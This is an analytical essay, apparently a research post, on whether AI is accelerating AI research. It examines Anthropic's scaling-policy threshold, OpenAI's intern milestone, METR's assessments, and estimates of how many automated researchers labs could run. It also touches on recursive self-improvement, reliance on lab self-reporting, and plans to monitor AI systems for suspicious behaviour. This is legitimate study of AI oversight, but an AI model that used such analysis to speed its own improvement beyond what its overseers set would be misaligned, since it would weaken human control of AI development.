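The July revision, version 3.4, addresses a problem with the word "expected", which is that nobody can observe how fast AI would have advanced without AI's help. For example, chips could become scarce and the easy ideas run out, so that human researchers alone would progress at half their old pace. If AI tools restored the old pace, AI would have doubled the rate of progress compared with what people would have achieved alone, but progress would be no faster than before.

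This could arguably have counted as dramatic acceleration under the April wording, but it does not under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) as revised in July. The revised policy also requires that the pace be double the fastest that Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI, and that the trend look likely to accelerate further. Anthropic says it wants to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI speeds up work on the next, but that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

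The reasoning is fair if runaway growth is the only concern. But in the example, half of all progress already depends on AI systems, and people would find it hard to continue without them. A government might want to know about that dependence even if the overall pace had not changed.

### OpenAI's intern

OpenAI has named its goals after research jobs, aiming first for an automated research intern and then for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI says it is "making strong progress" towards the automated researcher, a system that could advance both deep learning and alignment.

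In *Research acceleration*, a page published in September 2026, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had reached its intern milestone. It defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and decide what OpenAI should study.

OpenAI's intern standard is easier to meet than Anthropic's 2024 junior researcher standard, because the model only has to do a certain kind of task after someone else has defined it, rather than everything in the job. The intern would not have to do much of what the shadow evaluations showed to be difficult, such as deciding what evidence would settle a question.

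The intern also needs considerable supervision. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. That figure excludes failed tasks, so if agents had succeeded at 60% of all such tasks, for instance, they would have completed fewer than 30% without help.

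None of this contradicts OpenAI's claim, because its definition allows for human direction, and real interns ask for help too. But an AI intern that can do "a few days" of work may need attention several times on the first day, whereas Aschenbrenner's drop-in remote worker was supposed to work on its own for weeks.

### The share of research that Claude leads

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates the share of the company's AI R&D that Claude "leads", meaning it takes charge of the work under human supervision. The estimate rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. People soon cited the figure in political arguments about the company. Zvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, includes it in a list of complaints that a critic, Nathan Calvin, had put to Amodei.

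A rise of this size in six months is striking even if the ratings are rough, which they may well be because Anthropic used its own models to make them. The index also depends on how the company divides up its research. If Claude leads a thousand small debugging jobs and people lead one project that decides the next model's design, the share depends on how much weight that project gets.

A share of work does not convert directly into speed either. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest as before, a fixed set of projects would finish at most 1 / (1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. A laboratory could gain more than that, because AI also speeds up work that people lead. METR found that most of AI's contribution at Anthropic came from people using models as research assistants, according to The Indian Express. The index largely omits that contribution because it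 counts work that Claude leads, so it could stay low while research sped up considerably.

### Whether progress has doubled

In its August 2026 risk report, which covered models up to 15 July, Anthropic judged that AI R&D had sped up by less than a factor of 2. Zinner (2026) adds in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic was fairly confident that AI had not caused the faster progress of 2025, although it thought its models had become a key factor in keeping up the pace.

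METR checked Anthropic's Risk Report with access to the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the private report's figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, and thought the public version understated the acceleration. Even so, most of the researchers concerned, at METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the July models had not crossed the threshold.

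The measurements are so uncertain that the difference between 1.97 and 2 means very little. It still mattered because the policy attaches consequences to crossing a threshold, and Anthropic itself decided whether the models had crossed it.

METR's second report of the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), covers a longer period. METR's researchers studied internal data for 11 weeks and interviewed staff. They used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. From October 2025 to October 2026, the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast as before. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, so the data are consistent with an acceleration well below or well above double.

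METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, whose contribution was growing over time, and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. It saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would stop further progress, and human researchers were still in control.

The result depends heavily on models that the public cannot use. Anthropic finished training three of these between July and October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), Zvi writes that the speed-up was about 1.7 times in the system card, the safety document published with a model, for one of the company's Haiku models. Adding the newer internal models raised it to 1.9, according to Zvi. Someone who looked only at released models could argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged.

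The 1.9 estimate could be too high or too low. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warned the acceleration may be limited to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. Agents have been much weaker at the messier parts of research. Earlier scores may also have understated the older models' abilities, which would make recent progress look faster than it was. But if AI was already helping before October 2025, the old pace is too high a baseline and AI's true effect is larger than 1.9.

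#### What the staff reported

METR also used informal Slack polls and interviews to ask Anthropic's employees how much AI was helping them. Those using the most capable internal model estimated, on average, that AI made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, staff using Claude Mythos 5 had estimated about half that.

If these estimates were right and productivity translated directly into progress, Anthropic would have been advancing 12 times as fast, but it was advancing only about twice as fast. People may overestimate how much a tool helps them, and those who answer an informal poll about AI may be the keenest users. Some of the extra work may also matter little, since producing 12 times as many charts does not mean making 12 times as many discoveries. The gap between estimated productivity and actual progress is a good reason to keep productivity out of the definition,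 as Anthropic did in April, and it makes staff surveys a poor way to decide whether progress has doubled.

Surveys may be more useful for judging replacement, because people who work beside junior colleagues every day know what those colleagues do. But respondents still have to imagine a model with better tools and a few months of adjustment, and they may prefer one answer because they own shares in the company or fear for their jobs.

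#### A threshold met in advance

Anthropic then announced in its prospectus that it had met the threshold. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public and had to tell investors about the risks of its business. According to Zinner, it wrote in an amendment of 2 November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In a second amendment, filed on 10 November, it wrote that it had met it, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and not on observations of current models.

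The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, states that this model has not met the threshold, though Anthropic calls the assessment uncertain. It adds that the model does not seem close to replacing the company's whole research staff. The two documents are compatible because Anthropic can expect its pace to double without having a model that has doubled it. The policy has allowed for this since 2024, when it covered "observed or projected" growth.

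It makes sense for a warning to count expectations, because benchmark scores measure models that researchers have already built. By the time the scores show a faster trend, the acceleration is well under way. Anthropic acknowledged in its filings that it had previously failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. But outsiders can't check a forecast without seeing the evidence behind it, and Anthropic did not state which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when.

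Some readers thought AI had already crossed the threshold. Zvi quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read her colleagues' report alongside Anthropic's policy and concluded that dramatic acceleration seemed to have happened. Her colleagues were less sure about July's models, but Cotra was judging later data.

Crossing the threshold has less definite consequences than it did in 2024. Anthropic plans to keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research and systematic tests of how its models tend to behave. The policy commits Anthropic to delaying development only in certain cases, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors.

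Anthropic has since slowed down slightly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it. He announced with the essay on 30 November that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. He recommended 60 to 90 days. He said that models could not yet build their successors without human help, but might be able to "in the near future".

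### Who checks the answer

Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote their own definition, collected the data and announced the result. Both have reason to claim rapid progress because it attracts investors and staff. Anthropic also has a reason to deny it, because crossing a threshold creates work and invites regulation. These incentives may partly cancel out, but an outsider can't tell which was stronger in a particular judgement. GovAI similarly values Anthropic's risk reports and safety plans for their transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

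METR's investigation is the best check so far. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, although AI companies give it free tokens and access to their models. METR reached a less reassuring conclusion about the July models than the one Anthropic had published. But it could use only data that Anthropic agreed to share, and its assessment covers only Anthropic. OpenAI's claim about its intern rests on OpenAI's own measurements.

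Readers also have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a defence by Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for applying its scaling policy. He accepts that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but argues that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and help other developers accelerate too. His argument applies to research methods but is weaker for forecasts of future models' scores, which METR lists among the material it could not discuss. Knowing a predicted score would give a rival little help in reaching it.

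Researchers outside the laboratories have proposed measures that require less trust in the laboratories. Epoch AI's task ratings can show which parts of the job people still do, shadow evaluations let outside experts grade whole projects, and anyone can track the published scores of released models. None of these would have detected the recent acceleration at Anthropic in time, because the models that revealed it had not yet been released. An outside measure would have to include internal models, use the same benchmarks for every laboratory, and set a baseline that the companies could not revise as they approached it.

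## How many copies could run, and how fast

A lab with a model that can do a researcher's job can run as many copies of it as its chips allow. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Aschenbrenner expected perhaps 100 million human-equivalents by 2027, a number he worked out in a footnote. A human-equivalent is the amount of AI output he counts as one person's thinking, so one fast copy can count as several.

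### The footnote

The calculation starts with "10s of millions" of A100-equivalents, meaning enough chips to match that many of Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020. Aschenbrenner gives no exact count, but his result requires about 30 million:

30 million chips × $1 per chip-hour × 33,000 tokens per dollar ≈ 1 trillion tokens an hour

1 trillion tokens an hour ÷ 6,000 tokens per human hour ≈ 170 million human-equivalents

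A dollar rented an A100 for roughly an hour, or bought about 33,000 tokens from OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at $0.03 per thousand. A person who thinks at 100 tokens a minute gets through 6,000 in an hour. Aschenbrenner rounded his estimate of how many human-equivalent researchers could run from about 167 million up to 200 million, then halved it to keep half the chips free for experiments. Without the rounding, the halved figure would have been 83 million.

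A week has 168 hours, so 83 million human-equivalents running nonstop would work about as many hours as 350 million people working 40 hours a week.

He wrote that the exact numbers didn't matter much and that he only wanted to show the idea was plausible. That standard is easy to meet, since even a million automated researchers would outnumber a leading laboratory's research staff by thousands to one. But several of his inputs could be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

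### The chips

Aschenbrenner took his chip count from a later chapter, on the "trillion-dollar cluster". There he assumed that the largest training cluster would keep growing about threefold a year and that total investment in AI would double every year. The table counts chips in equivalents of the H100, the successor to the A100.

| Year | Largest training cluster | Cost of that cluster | Power for that cluster | Chips shipped worldwide in the year |
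|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100,000 | Billions of dollars | 0.1 GW | 5 to 10 million |
| 2026 | 1 million | Tens of billions | 1 GW | Tens of millions |
| 2028 | 10 million | Hundreds of billions | 10 GW | About 100 million |
| 2030 | 100 million | Over $1 trillion | 100 GW | Hundreds of millions |

If these trends continued, the world's AI chips would need as much power by 2030 as the United States produced in 2024, and making them would require four times the 2024 advanced chip production of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Aschenbrenner thought AGI would probably need a cluster costing about $100 billion or less.

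An H100 does roughly three times as much arithmetic as an A100, so his 30 million A100s are equivalent to about 10 million H100s. In 2027, halfway between the rows for 2026 and 2028, the largest training cluster would have about 3 million H100-equivalents. The other 7 million would have to come from the chips that serve customers, which he expected to outnumber the training chips.

The world already has that many. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, with an estimated power demand of more than 10 GW. Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity for 8-bit arithmetic, a common format for running models, grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the total would reach 39 million by January 2027. The industry would therefore add about 24 million during 2026,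 which also fits his forecast of "tens of millions".

But Aschenbrenner compares his automated researchers with the few hundred people at one leading laboratory, and a single laboratory has far fewer chips than the world does. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that OpenAI had access to about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. It would need nine times as many to match the footnote's figure. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) estimates that worldwide capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If OpenAI's fleet grew at rates between these two, it would reach 8 to 15 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. Aschenbrenner's count is therefore reasonable for one of the largest laboratories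 if growth doesn't slow.

Aschenbrenner was less accurate about what would limit supply. He expected electricity to be the biggest constraint and chips a smaller one, though he warned that the special memory AI chips use would be scarce in the near term. Two years later, a hardware shortage was holding back construction. In Hindustan Times' *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck*, Ivan Chiam of the research firm SemiAnalysis says there are not enough chips to fill the data centres companies are building. Local politics, which Aschenbrenner discussed mostly in terms of environmental rules and permits, has also become an obstacle. By one count, opposition and lawsuits blocked or delayed $156 billion of American data-centre projects in 2025.

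### Tokens per chip

The two prices in the footnote are a proxy for the number of tokens a chip can generate in an hour. If an A100 costs a dollar an hour and a dollar buys 33,000 tokens, then an A100 presumably generates 33,000 tokens an hour, or about nine a second.

This method works only if the price of tokens closely follows the cost of the chips that generate them. A company that charges twice what its chips cost gets twice as many tokens from each chip as the method suggests, and a company that sells at a loss gets fewer. Shortages also distort the estimate. The hourly rent for an Nvidia Blackwell chip rose from $2.75 to $4.08 in two months in early 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out*. Putting the new rent into Aschenbrenner's formula without changing the token price would have made the same chip appear to generate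 48% more tokens.

Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI allow a more direct check. Epoch AI estimated that about 480,000 of OpenAI's H100-equivalents were running models for users, and it estimated their output in two ways. First, it divided the computing power available by what GPT-5 probably needs for each token, which gave 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. Second, it multiplied about 4 billion daily ChatGPT messages by 4,000 tokens each and added a quarter for companies that use the model through their own software, which gave 20 trillion. Its final median estimate was 19 trillion.

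That is 1.6 million tokens an hour for each H100-equivalent, or roughly 550,000 for each A100-equivalent, compared with the 33,000 Aschenbrenner had assumed. If Epoch AI is right, OpenAI was getting about 16 times as much text from each unit of computing power as he had assumed for 2027. The price he used probably made chips look less productive than they were, and the models have also become cheaper to run.

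#### Constant prices

Aschenbrenner assumed that the best model of 2027 would cost about as much per token as the best model of 2024, even though it would be larger. Under the Chinchilla scaling laws, the best size for a model grows with the square root of its training compute. If effective compute rises by 5 orders of magnitude (OOMs), model size and the cost per token rise by 2.5 OOMs. He had attributed about half of the growth in effective compute to better algorithms. If those 2.5 OOMs of algorithmic progress also made models cheaper to run, they would offset the increase in size, and the cost per token would not change.

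His own best guess for algorithmic progress was closer to 2 OOMs, which would leave tokens about three times more expensive. He acknowledged that algorithms that save computing power in training don't always save it when the model runs, but noted that other techniques make models cheaper to run without making them cheaper to train. Prices have instead fallen. Epoch AI lists GPT-5 at $10 per million output tokens, a third of GPT-4 Turbo's price. OpenAI could charge less partly because it had not simply made the model bigger. Epoch AI guesses that GPT-5 uses only 50 to 300 billion parameters per token.

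#### Reading as well as writing

The footnote counts only what the model writes, but an agent reads much more than it writes. At each step, it uses the instructions, the files it has opened and everything it has done so far. To avoid processing all of this again, companies store the intermediate results in a cache and charge less for tokens read from it.

*AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (Tom's Hardware) reports data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. In August 2026, agents used 7.3 trillion tokens there and people used 1.4 trillion. More than 85% of the agents' tokens came from cached prompts. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes a test of chips based on long coding sessions in which over 95% of the input is cached.

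Cached text takes little compute to process, but it occupies memory on the chip for as long as the agent is working. The number of agents a chip can run depends on its memory as well as its arithmetic, and A100-equivalents do not capture memory. Li's index of chips for agent work does include it, and by that measure the world's capacity grew 4.6-fold in the year when 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT, the index assumes that each request has 262,000 tokens in the cache and adds about 1,000 new ones. In that case, Nvidia's GB300 can serve eight times as many requests as the older H200. The index describes theoretical performance, and when Epoch AI tried a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 reached about half of that.

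On OSWorld 2.0, a test of long office tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote 224,000 tokens per task at a cost of about $72. Because that cost includes reading, a dollar paid for only 3,100 tokens of output, less than a tenth of Aschenbrenner's 33,000. Agents that operate a computer also have to read screenshots, so their cost per output token is probably near the high end. Even so, estimates of the number of agents based on prices should use the price of the whole job.

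### Tokens per hour of human work

Aschenbrenner called his figure of 100 tokens a minute for human thought a rough estimate, and it is low. Epoch AI uses 380 words a minute, or about 500 tokens. Changing only that figure reduces his 83 million human-equivalents to 17 million.

A bigger weakness of comparing tokens with human thoughts is that, by this measure, AI companies already run the equivalent of millions of workers, yet nobody has noticed such a workforce. Google's models processed 980 trillion tokens in July 2025, or 1.3 trillion an hour. The Hindustan Times article on computing shortages reports that traffic through OpenAI's API, the service that lets other companies' software use its models, grew from 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025 to 15 billion in late March 2026, which is 0.9 trillion an hour. Aschenbrenner expected about a trillion an hour in 2027. By his conversion,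 Google was running some 220 million human-equivalents in the summer of 2025. These totals include text the models read, but even a tenth of Google's figure would equal 22 million people working around the clock.

A better conversion compares the tokens a model uses on a whole task with the time a person needs to finish it. Epoch AI looked at METR's software tasks and found that GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, or 17 to 170 times the 6,000 in the footnote. On OSWorld 2.0, Opus 4.8 wrote about 140,000 tokens per hour of human work, based on a median human time of 1.6 hours per task, but it finished only a fifth of the tasks.

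The agents need so many tokens partly because they write out steps that a person takes without putting them into words, and they try approaches that fail. Other work needs far fewer. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 can translate a text with many fewer tokens than a human translator would use in thought, so no single conversion will suit every job.

#### Epoch AI's digital workers

Epoch AI used both conversions to estimate how many "digital workers" OpenAI could deploy in late 2025. Dividing 19 trillion tokens a day by the 240,000 tokens a person would think in an eight-hour day gives 80 million workers. Dividing the same total by the number of tokens GPT-5 needs for eight hours of METR's tasks gives 2.4 to 24 million. Epoch AI combined the two estimates into a median of 7 million, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

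The interval is wide enough to include both the workforce of a large company and the whole American workforce. Epoch AI's estimate covers only tasks that AI can already do, so it doesn't mean that OpenAI could take over 7 million jobs. For example, a laboratory could apply the estimate to writing code for experiments, but not to choosing which experiments to run.

Other analysts had estimated the number of AI workers by dividing a company's computing power by that of a human brain. Epoch AI did this using figures of 10²⁵ operations a day for OpenAI and 10¹⁵ a second for a brain, and got only about 100,000 workers. Measuring the tokens needed for real tasks seems a sounder basis, because nobody knows how many operations a brain performs and there is no reason to expect a language model to need the same number.

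#### How much each input matters

The table shows what happens to Aschenbrenner's 83 million, after he sets aside half the chips, when one or two inputs change.

| Change to the calculation | Human-equivalents |
|---|---|
| None | 83 million |
| 10 million A100-equivalents instead of 30 million | 28 million |
| GPT-5's price, 100,000 tokens per dollar | 250 million |
| Opus 4.8's cost on OSWorld 2.0, 3,100 tokens of output per dollar | 8 million |
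| 550,000 tokens per chip-hour, from Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI | 1.4 billion |
| Human thought at 500 tokens a minute | 17 million |
| 100,000 to 1 million tokens per hour of human work | 500,000 to 5 million |
| 550,000 tokens per chip-hour and 100,000 to 1 million per hour of human work | 8 to 80 million |
| $45 of model use per hour of human work | 330,000 |

Aschenbrenner greatly underestimated both how many tokens chips can generate and how many tokens agents need to complete tasks. These errors affect his estimate in opposite directions. With both corrected, it is near the top of the plausible range.

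The last row is based on the cost of completed work instead of tokens. On OSWorld 2.0, Opus 4.8 cost $72 for work that takes a person 1.6 hours, or $45 per human hour. At $1 per chip-hour, a fleet of 30 million chips earns $30 million an hour, enough to pay for 670,000 workers at $45 an hour, or about 330,000 if half the chips run experiments. I would be surprised if the true number were this low, because OSWorld 2.0 tasks are expensive and a lab runs its own model at cost. The gap between 330,000 and 80 million depends mostly on how efficiently an agent works, which can't be determined from the chip count or the token price.

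### Trading copies for speed

Running more copies helps when a laboratory can divide the work, but much less when each step depends on the one before, as in a long proof or a difficult debugging session. That kind of work benefits more from serial speed, which is how fast one copy thinks.

A chip generates text most efficiently when it serves many copies at once, because it can read the model's weights from memory once for all of them. Engineers can speed up a single copy by spreading its arithmetic over many chips, but the chips then spend more of their time exchanging results. Aschenbrenner cites an estimate by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt that a laboratory can replace *k*³ parallel copies with one copy that runs *k*² times faster. In theory this works even when *k* is 100 or more.

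Suppose a laboratory has *N* copies running at *s* times human speed. After the trade, it has *N*/*k*³ copies at *s* × *k*² times human speed, and their total output is

(*N* / *k*³) × (*s* × *k*²) = *N* × *s* / *k*

The laboratory therefore pays for speed by losing total output, which falls by a factor of *k*.

Aschenbrenner assumed that copies would start at about 5 times human speed, based on GPT-4's speed at release. He took *k* to be about 5 and concluded that the laboratory could run a million copies at about 100 times human speed. But a million copies at that speed do the work of 100 million people, the same as the laboratory had before, so running them faster would not have reduced total output.

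He seems to have treated his 100 million human-equivalents as 100 million copies. If each copy already works at 5 times human speed, 100 million human-equivalents are only 20 million copies. Dividing 20 million by 5³, or 125, gives 160,000 copies.

| *k* | Copies | Speed compared with a person | Human-equivalents in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 million | 5 times | 100 million |
| 2 | 2.5 million | 20 times | 50 million |
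| 3 | 740,000 | 45 times | 33 million |
| 5 | 160,000 | 125 times | 20 million |
| 10 | 20,000 | 500 times | 10 million |

The slip makes him overstate the number of fast copies about sixfold. This only slightly weakens his argument, because 160,000 researchers who each think 125 times faster than a person would still be an extraordinary staff. But it means a laboratory has to choose between running as many copies as possible and running them as fast as possible.

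The speeds also depend on the assumption that a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute. A copy at 5 times that speed writes 500 tokens a minute, which is roughly Epoch AI's estimate of how fast people think. On that estimate, the first copies would be no faster than a person, and the copies said to run at 125 times human speed would run at about 25 times.

A copy would finish work more slowly than its token speed suggests. By Aschenbrenner's measure, a copy running at 100 times human speed writes 10,000 tokens a minute. If it needs 100,000 tokens for a task that takes a person an hour, as GPT-5 sometimes did, it finishes in ten minutes, six times as fast as the person. If it needs a million, it takes an hour and forty minutes. Several copies could share such a task, and a better model would waste fewer tokens. Even so, a laboratory that measures speed in tokens may expect to finish a year's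 research within a week when the work would take several months.

#### 100 million at 100 times human speed

Aschenbrenner then predicts 100 million automated researchers, each working at 100 times human speed, soon after AI research can run without people. Each would do a year's work in a few days. Together they would equal 10 billion human researchers, 100 times his original total.

Trading copies for speed lowers the total output, so Aschenbrenner relies on new algorithms for further gains. He expects the automated researchers to begin by making themselves 10 or 100 times faster. His evidence is Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which came out a year after the original GPT-4, performed about as well on reasoning benchmarks, and ran about ten times faster. If a few hundred people could find a gain like that in a year, he argues, millions of automated researchers should find one very quickly.

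The fall in the cost of running models since 2024 confirms that gains of that size occur. But Flash matched a model that was by then a year old, while Google's and OpenAI's best models were more expensive. A laboratory during an intelligence explosion would presumably want copies of its newest model, and would again have to choose between cheap copies and smart ones. Faster answers are also not necessarily cheaper. Going from 20 million copies at 5 times human speed to 100 million at 100 times requires five times as many copies and a twentyfold gain in speed, and a model that responds sooner supplies only the speed.

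### The country of geniuses

Amodei reached a similar number of copies with a shorter argument. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he wrote that the computers used to train a powerful model could then run millions of instances of it, based on the cluster sizes he expected by about 2027. Each instance would take in information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He summed this up as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

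His claim about the training computers is easy to check roughly. Training a model takes about 6 arithmetic operations per parameter per token, and running it takes about 2. The size of the model cancels out, so in the time it takes to train a model on *D* tokens, the same computers could generate about 3*D* tokens. Assuming a 100-day training run on 15 trillion tokens, the number used for Llama 3, the computers could generate 45 trillion tokens in another 100 days, or about 19 billion an hour. By Aschenbrenner's conversion, that is about 3 million human-equivalents.

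A million instances at 10 times human speed are 10 million human-equivalents. A laboratory would reach that if it trained on 50 trillion tokens in the same 100 days. Running the instances at 100 times human speed would require about ten times that output from its computers. All these figures are somewhat optimistic, because chips usually do less useful arithmetic when generating text than when training. So the slow end of Amodei's range was a fairly safe prediction for 2027, while the fast end depended on better algorithms or on chips beyond the training cluster.

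In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei described a larger country. He asked readers to imagine 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027, and added that AI systems can work hundreds of times faster than people. Writing as if to a national security adviser, he warned that such a country might be the most serious threat to national security in a century (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026). Axios reports that he strongly believes it will exist within a year or two.

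He offered 50 million as an example ("imagine, say"), not a calculated estimate. If each of the 50 million worked at 200 times human speed, together they would do the work of 10 billion people, the same total as Aschenbrenner's 100 million at 100 times. Either the estimate has grown about a hundredfold from the middle of the 2024 range, or he meant the number and the speed as two separate ways to convey an advantage. The thought experiment works either way, but it isn't a sound basis for deciding how many data centres to build.

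AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario from 2025, is much more explicit about hardware. It predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed on only 6% of its computing power. Most would run on purpose-built chips, after large gains in algorithmic efficiency. The forecast equates 50 times human speed with 500 words a second, which implies that people think at 10 words a second, or 600 a minute. Aschenbrenner assumes that people think more slowly. By his standard, the same copies would run at 300 times human speed or more, and a million of them would amount to at least 300 million human-equivalents.

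These forecasts differ more than they appear to, because each assumes a different human thinking speed when comparing AI with people. Aschenbrenner assumes 100 tokens a minute, Epoch AI about 500, and AI 2027 perhaps 800. The forecasts would be much easier to compare if they gave tokens per second and the number of tokens needed to finish a task.

### How many agents the chips of 2027 could run

Epoch AI has since repeated its estimate for the whole industry. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, started from the supply of high-bandwidth memory, which limits AI chip production. They used projected shipments from 2025 to 2027 to estimate how many chips manufacturers could build, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip could run at once. They counted each continuously running session, for example in Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, as one agent.

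By one estimate, the chips could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents running the best models available at the time. Working nonstop, the agents would log as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees, compared with about 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. A full week contains 4.2 40-hour working weeks, so this is equivalent to about 33 to 167 million sessions running at any one time.

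The top of that range matches the 170 million human-equivalents in Aschenbrenner's footnote, but it covers every company's chips. A laboratory with a tenth of those chips could run 3 to 17 million sessions, or 2 to 8 million if it kept half its chips for experiments. These are the best current estimates for a single laboratory, and they are roughly a tenth of what he expected or less. Delays in building data centres could mean that laboratories reach these numbers later.

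The choice of model makes a larger difference than the uncertainty about chips. Li and Bye estimate that the same hardware could support 1.9 billion agents if it ran DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, and that these agents would match the hours of 8 billion full-time workers. A company that needs invoices sorted might accept less capable agents in exchange for more of them, but a laboratory would gain nothing from a billion agents that choose its experiments badly.

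A laboratory might not use its chips this way, because its customers want them too. Aschenbrenner divided the fleet between automated researchers and experiments, leaving nothing for customers. In late 2025, OpenAI used about 44% of its computing power to run models, mostly for its users. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found in May that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. OpenAI had already shut down its video app Sora, partly to free chips for other products, and Anthropic had begun to limit its customers' use at busy times. When demand exceeds capacity, a laboratory loses sales by giving chips to automated researchers.

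The shortage may not last. Li and Bye calculate that if only a fifth of the computing power earned money at current prices, AI companies would take in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. Even if the leading developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Prices might collapse, or a large share of the chips might have no paying customers. A laboratory with idle chips could run millions of agents on its own research for little more than the cost of electricity.

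## Whether limited compute for experiments holds the researchers back

Millions of automated researchers would still need chips to test their ideas. AI research needs labour from people or agents, who think up experiments, program them and interpret the results. It also needs experiment compute, the computing power used to train and run models to find out which ideas work. A laboratory that copies its automated researchers gets more labour but no more experiment compute. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner imagines the copies "sitting around waiting for their jobs to finish" and calls limited compute probably the most important bottleneck to an intelligence explosion.

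The copies also compete with the experiments for chips, so he set aside half the fleet. A laboratory with idle agents could use their chips for experiments, but even reassigning every agent's chips would only double its experiment compute.

Aschenbrenner claims that a million times more research labour would get at least ten times as much out of the same experiment compute, so algorithms would improve ten times as fast. The trend would rise from 0.5 orders of magnitude a year to 5, a decade of progress in one year. He doesn't expect research to become a million times faster, but considers a tenfold gain "conservative if anything".

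### Getting more out of the same chips

He first argues that researchers can learn a lot from small experiments. They usually test an idea on a small model and use scaling laws to predict how it will perform on a large one. Google's researchers trained the original Transformer, the design behind today's language models, on only 8 GPUs for a few days. By 2027, he writes, a "small" model will be the size of GPT-4, and a laboratory's training cluster could run 100,000 experiments a year at GPT-4's level, or tens of millions at GPT-3's.

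The figure of 100,000 comes from the 5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) of growth in effective compute he expected between GPT-4 and 2027. Only 2 or 3 of those OOMs come from extra chips, so the cluster could repeat GPT-4's training run with the original algorithms about 100 to 1,000 times. The rest of the 100,000 experiments depend on better algorithms. If 100 million human-equivalents share 100,000 experiments, there is one experiment for every thousand of them.

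Small experiments can also mislead. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite estimates that the algorithms used in pretraining, the initial training on text, have improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If many improvements help only in large runs, researchers who test on small models will miss them. Cunningham and colleagues also offer a more hopeful explanation, which is that laboratories may have looked for improvements that suit large runs because they expected to have more chips every year. A laboratory short of compute would have reason to look for other kinds.

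Aschenbrenner's second argument is that careful researchers waste fewer experiments. A thousand automated researchers could each spend the equivalent of a month checking the code before anyone starts a run. Colleagues he asked at AI laboratories agreed that avoiding silly bugs and running only the most informative experiments would cut the compute needed for most projects by a factor of 3 to 10. This is probably his strongest argument, because it requires patience more than genius, and the top of that range would be enough by itself. But the estimate comes from an informal conversation, and a laboratory can make the saving only once.

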